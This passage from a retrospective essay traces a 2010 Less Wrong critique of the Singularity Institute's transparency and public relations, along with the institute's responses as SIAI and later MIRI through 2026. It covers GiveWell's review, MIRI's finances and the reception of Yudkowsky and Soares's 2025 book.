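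The author offered no calculation to support the number, saying that people's intuitions are often more reliable than explicit calculations of this kind. But intuition gave inconsistent results too. The author suggested that the probability would rise to 10^-6 if Yudkowsky showed a strong ability to attract and work with collaborators. Another user pointed out that the two figures implied a chance of no more than one in a thousand that he would ever do so. Yet Yudkowsky already had a close collaborator, Marcello Herreshoff, and this user had worked with Yudkowsky without difficulty at a three-day workshop in March. The author then decided that 10^-6 had been far too high, because anybody's chance of playing a crucial part in eliminating existential risk was very small. This made the figures more consistent, but it also removed most of the criticism of Yudkowsky, since a similarly low estimate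 would apply to anybody.

Some of the argument was about what the sentence meant. A commenter noted that on one reading the probability was 1, since Yudkowsky was already the institute's main researcher. In October the author explained that "project" had meant a unilateral attempt by Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer people to build a Friendly AI that would rapidly improve itself. It did not include his advocacy, which might be highly valuable. This narrower event is less likely, but the author had not described it when giving the number.

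### What a transparent institute would publish

Yvain's reply to the last post was the most useful on transparency. He said the author had given a vague impression that SIAI was opaque but only one concrete example, the missing "Mistakes" page. He thought the page was not a bad idea, but as far as he knew, GiveWell was about the only charity that had one, so he didn't see its absence as a special failing of SIAI. He also objected to comparing SIAI with charities that fight tuberculosis, because SIAI was still doing basic research and had no such results to count, just as the Manhattan Project could not have been measured in cities destroyed per year while it was still going on.

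Both points are right, though neither excuses secrecy. The government that paid for the Manhattan Project could send physicists to inspect the work, but SIAI's donors had no similar way to check on theirs. An institute doing basic research can still publish its plans, its budget and the problems it has solved or given up on. The author eventually conceded that the post should have defined an appropriate level of openness and cited Karnofsky's tentative list of questions for existential-risk charities.

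Yudkowsky attacked the advice to "assume the worst" about opaque charities as irrational, because it meant acting on the worst possible case instead of the expected one. He challenged the author to define "the worst", give odds for a bet on it, and name a neutral party who could inspect SIAI's finances and decide the bet. The author later agreed that the advice was irrational if taken literally, but said the phrase was shorthand for assuming that things are considerably worse than they look.

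Yudkowsky also complained that the author had set no standard, and predicted that critics would always set it just above whatever SIAI did. The complaint was fair, but the prediction was less so because it gave him a reason to discount any future critic, including one with a reasonable standard. He said that the institute had become more transparent under Vassar and that this would continue, but he gave no examples in that reply.

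The comparison with health charities hurt the author's case more than the argument about openness did. The author recommended VillageReach and Stop TB over SIAI even to donors who cared most about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman found this baffling. Airedale thought the author preferred the two charities to every other option, which was plausible because the author had given only to VillageReach. Yudkowsky said he had difficulty taking the recommendation seriously.

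Readers also wondered why the author had skipped the obvious alternative of funding the Future of Humanity Institute. Orthonormal had recommended this under the first post to anyone who wanted an academically respectable case for taking existential risk seriously. It was the best practical reply, because it addressed the author's worry about credibility without making donors wait for a new organisation. Funding the institute would not have fully separated donors from Yudkowsky, though. Its director, Nick Bostrom, had invited him to write two chapters of a book on global catastrophic risks, which one commenter took as evidence that he was not a crackpot.

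Removing the comparison did not undo the damage, because many readers had already decided that the author was hostile to existential-risk charities. The author had actually reasoned that giving to GiveWell's recommended charities strengthens a culture of effective philanthropy, which would lower existential risk in the long run. The author admitted that this was far from obvious and that no reader could have guessed it.

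### The author's eight mistakes

In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published on 1 October 2010, the author recognised the irony of having told SIAI to take more care over public relations and then neglecting to do so.

Three of the eight mistakes concerned how the author had made the criticisms. The first was to begin during the Summit, when the staff could not respond. The author said that XiXiDu's post had prompted the timing more than anything else, but accepted that the timing looked premeditated and that it would have been better to wait until a week after the event. The author had also not shown the drafts to a supporter of the institute, and had written the last two posts while upset by comments that seemed to be in bad faith. The author thought those two posts were partly written to satisfy a need for self-expression.

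Two more of the mistakes the author listed concerned fairness. The first was criticising SIAI without praising anything it did well, which led readers to take the posts for a campaign. The second was criticising Yudkowsky personally without thoroughly exploring other ways of making the point. Several readers had said that the personal criticism made them uncomfortable. One would have preferred an email, but the author had replied that Yudkowsky did not appear to be reading private messages.

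The remaining mistakes were failures to explain. The author had given the one-in-a-billion estimate before the reasons for it, called for transparency without mentioning a sceptical prior about charities in general, and brought up VillageReach and Stop TB without saying why. Readers who did not share GiveWell's burden of proof naturally thought the author was singling out SIAI.

The reaction to the estimate is also weak evidence for the first post's theory. The audience found the estimate incredible, and some readers then discounted the author's other arguments. One commenter even said it would be a mistake for Yudkowsky to engage until the author's rationality had improved.

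Most of this is about presentation, but the author also withdrew some of the substantive criticism. After long discussions with Shulman, the author admitted to "crucial misconceptions about some of SIAI's activities" and to having misread some of its policies in ways that made them look worse. Some of the work the author had not known about seemed to have significant positive value. The post does not identify the activities or the policies, so readers could not tell which of the August criticisms depended on the errors.

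The author still thought that some actions by SIAI's staff had probably increased existential risk, and still disagreed with Nesov about tact. The author also thought the sceptical prior was even more appropriate for existential risk than for ordinary charity, because the results lie so far in the future that there is little to correct a biased estimate. But the author no longer assumed the worst by default, and now thought that funding a charity that was not transparent would probably do slight good, though far less than funding the best transparent one.

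The author's view of SIAI itself changed more. In August the author had believed that donations to it did net harm. In a comment written after the first conversations with Shulman, the author said that SIAI might be worthy of funding, and that they would certainly be willing to donate if a highly credible outside evaluator such as GiveWell strongly recommended it.

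## What the institute did about the criticisms, 2011 to 2026

GiveWell examined the institute, as the author had wanted, but declined to recommend it. Holden Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, had a long exchange that year with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute, and published his reasons on Less Wrong in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director by then, agreed with much of the criticism and published much more about the institute's work, but several of the author's requests went unanswered.

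### GiveWell's verdict

In the 2011 interview, the staff told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for extra money. They attributed their lack of impressive achievements partly to changes of direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare but dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

After GiveWell published the notes, one of the institute's people complained on Less Wrong that Karnofsky had picked an employee who knew little about its plans, and that no leader had seen the notes beforehand. Karnofsky answered that Michael Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer had both sent corrections. The complainant thanked him and admitted they hadn't known this. The institute seems to have been disorganised on this occasion rather than secretive.

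Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was much harsher than the interview. He called the institute's new strategic plan and monthly updates improvements in transparency, but he still found no clear goals to judge it by, apart from basic ones like designing a new website and vague ones like publishing more papers. He also had not seen the institute admit that it had fallen short and explain what it would change. The 2009 theft, which equaled about 22 percent of that year's budget, bothered him too, and he knew of no satisfactory public account of it.

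He had three main objections to the institute's reasoning:

- Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design of a Friendly AI, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it.
- The institute ignored the difference between an "agent", which acts on its conclusions, and a "tool", which only displays them, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought tools were much safer and the normal way to build software. (AI companies have since built agents all the same, which weakens this objection.)
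- He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, much as the author had in 2010. His advice is only partly independent support for the author's, because the author had already learned a lot from GiveWell.

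After reading a draft, Muehlhauser conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he added that the institute was making "comprehensive changes". He argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that it still deserved donations. Karnofsky counted the concession in the institute's favour and had a generally good impression of the new leadership.

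### Plans, minutes and the missing "Mistakes" page

Some time before Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser told Less Wrong readers that the institute had started from almost nothing on transparency. The author's August 2010 complaint was therefore fair, by the account of the man who later ran the institute. Muehlhauser was publishing monthly progress reports and had answered readers' questions in public. He planned an annual report and a web page for the strategic plan and tax filings.

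Wei Dai, a regular contributor, wanted the institute to publish the reasons for every major decision and the measures it used to judge its projects. He suggested releasing board minutes. Carl Shulman worried that this would stop people from speaking frankly about possible speakers, partners and recruits. Muehlhauser agreed, and added that the staff would have to spend a lot of time explaining each decision or face criticism for choices that looked arbitrary. Most of the arguments took place outside board meetings anyway. He wanted to explain more of the institute's strategy in writing, but he expected to learn more from an hour each with two well-informed researchers than from four hours of writing for casual readers. He also feared sounding crazy to readers who lacked the background.

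Anna Salamon was more candid, writing that she had used similar excuses about time when her real reason was that she didn't want to alienate people or start conflicts she couldn't predict. Her admission shows a conflict between the author's requests for transparency and a better public image. An institute that publishes all its strategic thinking will also publish ideas that outsiders find incredible, and the author had not said which request mattered more.

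The best example of openness from this period is an October 2013 strategy discussion, which MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. Karnofsky had called the meeting with two critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, the former physics student whose donation the author had cited. Karnofsky began by saying that the three of them often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, then added, "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." He had been in contact with MIRI for nearly three years, so an ordinary donor had little chance of knowing either.

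Muehlhauser then said he had moved the institute's focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because nobody else would do it and partly because it attracted more capable people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for this research. Amodei questioned whether every component of a safe AI had to be built with safety in mind, and gave the example of a vision system trained by statistical methods. Yudkowsky said he would mostly be comfortable with such a component, but not with one that could change the system's goals. MIRI edited the transcript before publishing it but left these disagreements in.

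There is no evidence that the "Mistakes" page ever appeared, and no known statement from the institute credits the four posts with any of these changes. A commenter linked to the first post in a January 2012 discussion of the institute's image, so the criticism had not been forgotten. Its influence is unproven, though, while Karnofsky's pressure is much better documented.

### The notes of 24 February 2014

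On that date, the author added a note to each of the four posts, stating that the institute had changed substantially since 2010 and that the criticisms "don't apply to MIRI as presently constituted". The author added nothing else to the second post, which was about other existential risks.

In the most informative note, on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, the author wrote that the post had turned out to rely on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI". The author still thought its concerns were legitimate, but relatively less important than they had seemed in 2010. On *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, the author regretted the "unnecessary negative connotations", which had slipped in despite a conscious effort to avoid them, and would have framed things differently. The author expressed the same regret about the tone of the transparency post, and also admitted to miscommunicating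 there by not explaining the reasoning in enough detail.

In the notes, the author did not withdraw the claim that SIAI had been opaque in 2010, or say which changes had made the criticisms obsolete. Muehlhauser's reports and the published transcript are plausible candidates, but "don't apply" was too generous for some of the requests, since MIRI still had no known "Mistakes" page and had not published the comparison of risks that the author wanted.

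### The institute's claims and its chance of success

The author had asked SIAI to set out its fundamental claims. Muehlhauser and Salamon did this in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself could rapidly become far more capable than people. Muehlhauser considered the paper the institute's first summary of its main arguments in clear academic form. Karnofsky objected that it assumed a powerful AI would be an agent.

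The institute does not appear to have publicly confirmed or corrected the two claims the author attributed to it. In 2012 a reader complained about the claim that no other charity offered a higher expected return on a donation. Another reader remembered hearing it but couldn't find the source.

The institute answered the request for numbers least well, although Yudkowsky's own rule for choosing a charity depended on them. After the institute became MIRI, a reader's post, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asked why it thought its chance of success was neither tiny nor large. Yudkowsky replied that "sometimes the impossible can be done" and that he did not know how to estimate the probability of that. His main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was working on the problem, so funding researchers ought to produce progress, as it would in ordinary mathematics.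 The reader had the stronger argument, because, as another participant pointed out, getting 80 percent of the way there would not help if somebody else's unsafe AI arrived before MIRI finished.

Shulman came closer to answering. He believed that MIRI had reduced existential risk, though by less than 10 percentage points, and argued that a much smaller effect could justify the cost. Governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, although the yearly chance of one like the dinosaur-killer was about one in 100 million. Suppose this spending removed a whole century of that risk, or one chance in a million. The price of preventing one extinction is then:

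$100 million ÷ 0.000001 = $100 trillion

At that price, spending $10 million on MIRI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten million. The comparison shows how little MIRI would have to achieve, but is no evidence that MIRI achieves even that. It also doesn't compare MIRI with the other ways of making AI safer that a donor could fund instead.

### Private research and public accounts

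In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its research private by default because it feared that publication would speed up the creation of dangerous AI. Its staff had given Karnofsky a similar reason in 2011 for being wary of patents and commercial products. The policy may have been wise, but it gave outsiders less research to judge. Large donors still gave, and MIRI (2024) reported that it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019 because of major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and cuts to its research ambitions.

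MIRI is now more open about its finances. It reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and forecast $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it put that year's spending at about $7.1 million, roughly eleven times what the institute spent in 2010. It expected to need about $8 million for 2026 and wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million. It had $10 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. Donors can follow this reasoning and compare the forecasts with actual spending.

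It is harder to find out what the money achieved. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. An employee replied that MIRI publishes some of this but no exhaustive list. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try odd projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one, and was not trying to be secretive. The employee added that donors who wanted a specific, measurable product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI".

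The reader pointed out that other charities whose plans change still explain which projects worked and which failed. The employee gave a personal view, stressing that it was not MIRI's official position. The employee counted the early work on the theory of agents and the 2025 book as clear successes, and considered a large research push in 2020 and 2021 a good bet that produced "(essentially) nothing". Such an admission belongs on a "Mistakes" page, but a donor had to ask for it twice, and it is in a comment thread.

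The fundraiser brought in just over $1.6 million from supporters, according to MIRI (2025), enough to secure a matching grant of the same size. The total was a little over half the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) disclosed another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The two gifts were about four-fifths of the roughly $16 million raised in all. As in 2010, MIRI depends on a few rich supporters, who can ask questions in private that smaller donors have to ask on a forum.

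### The "arrogance problem"

In January 2012 Muehlhauser asked Less Wrong for help with the institute's image. In *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012), he wrote that readers had taken one of his essays the wrong way. He blamed himself, and thought it was part of a pattern of the institute "seeming too arrogant and (perhaps) being too arrogant". He wanted to hear the worst examples.

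Most of the advice was to achieve something and publish it. One reader asked for more formal mathematical results. Another, who had been through graduate school in physics, said that physicists take a lack of modesty as a sign of a crank. When Muehlhauser offered Yudkowsky's early work, the sequences and a popular Harry Potter fan fiction as evidence of ability, a reader said that to outsiders these looked like an eleven-year-old document that the institute itself considered out of date, some blog posts and a rewritten children's story. But someone else had found the fan fiction very useful for getting people their own age to take existential risk seriously.

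Yudkowsky thought that observers had "simply made up" much of the arrogance because they were instinctively alarmed by anyone who aimed above their social status. XiXiDu answered with quotations, including one in which Yudkowsky described leaving an AI conference early because the ordinary researchers there were so far below the famous ones. Somebody asked whether any of the quoted statements was false, and others replied that this did not matter if the subject was public relations. Vladimir Nesov and the author had reached a similar impasse in 2010.

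Yudkowsky also challenged his critics to find anywhere he had called himself a mathematical genius. This was not the disclaimer the author had asked for, and Yudkowsky does not appear to have made one since. Vassar is not known to have commented publicly on the people whom the institute's claims put off.

In 2013 the institute took its present name, MIRI. Muehlhauser said in October of that year that other organisations had taken over the rationality training and community-building that had occupied it for most of its history. The change made MIRI look more like the research institute its critics had wanted, though nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders thought better of it.

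### The book and its messenger

MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning the public. It now has a communications team and a policy team (MIRI, 2025). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that if anybody uses anything like current methods to build an AI far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die, and they insist that this is not hyperbole.

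The first request in the 2010 criticisms was that the institute avoid claims people would find incredible. MIRI has since put such a claim on the cover of a bestseller. But it did do something about the other half of the problem, that listeners had no reason to trust the speaker. The book carried praise from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general and former White House security officials. Praise for a book does not commit anyone to its conclusion, but this is still a large change from 2012, when Karnofsky complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements.

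According to MIRI, millions of people watched interviews with the two writers, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI reported this while asking for donations, and acknowledged that it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

Clara Collier reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk* and found it more accessible than the writers' earlier work but less coherent. She complained that they drew the same conclusions about modern neural networks as they had about the very different systems they imagined in 2008. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied on the forum that the type of system had never been central to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful AI would be very hard to make safe. Another user objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and that the stronger claim must depend on how real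 systems work. This is a good objection, though it applies more to the title than to the case for caution.

By 2026 MIRI's warning sounded less strange. The heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, and MIRI published a response. In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. It also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. MIRI said that policymakers had only recently become aware of a danger it had been describing for more than two decades. Progress in AI probably did more to change their minds than any improvement in how MIRI presented itself.

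The complaint about Yudkowsky himself has returned almost unchanged. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum thanked him for his writing and begged him to stop appearing in public. Its writer thought he was not a charismatic speaker, had few conventional credentials, wore distracting clothes and had damaged the cause by accepting $10,000 for a chaotic debate with an anonymous opponent. The post cited an online poll in which 300 of 571 people said that nobody should take him seriously. But the voters were self-selected, and the poll did not show whether hearing him had made them more or less worried about AI.

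Others had already argued the opposite on Less Wrong. One reader thought that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would believe there was a problem, and that the people who dislike him matter less than those who like him enough to fund his institute and the organisations he inspired. Two readers said that one of his bleakest posts had persuaded them to try working on AI safety themselves. But another described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky and his followers reminded him of a cult.

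Both effects are evidently real, but these anecdotes cannot show which is larger. Neither side has produced a survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 testing how warnings of extinction, or the person giving them, change people's concern. MIRI said in December 2025 that it needed to hire somebody to measure which of its messages and arguments were working.
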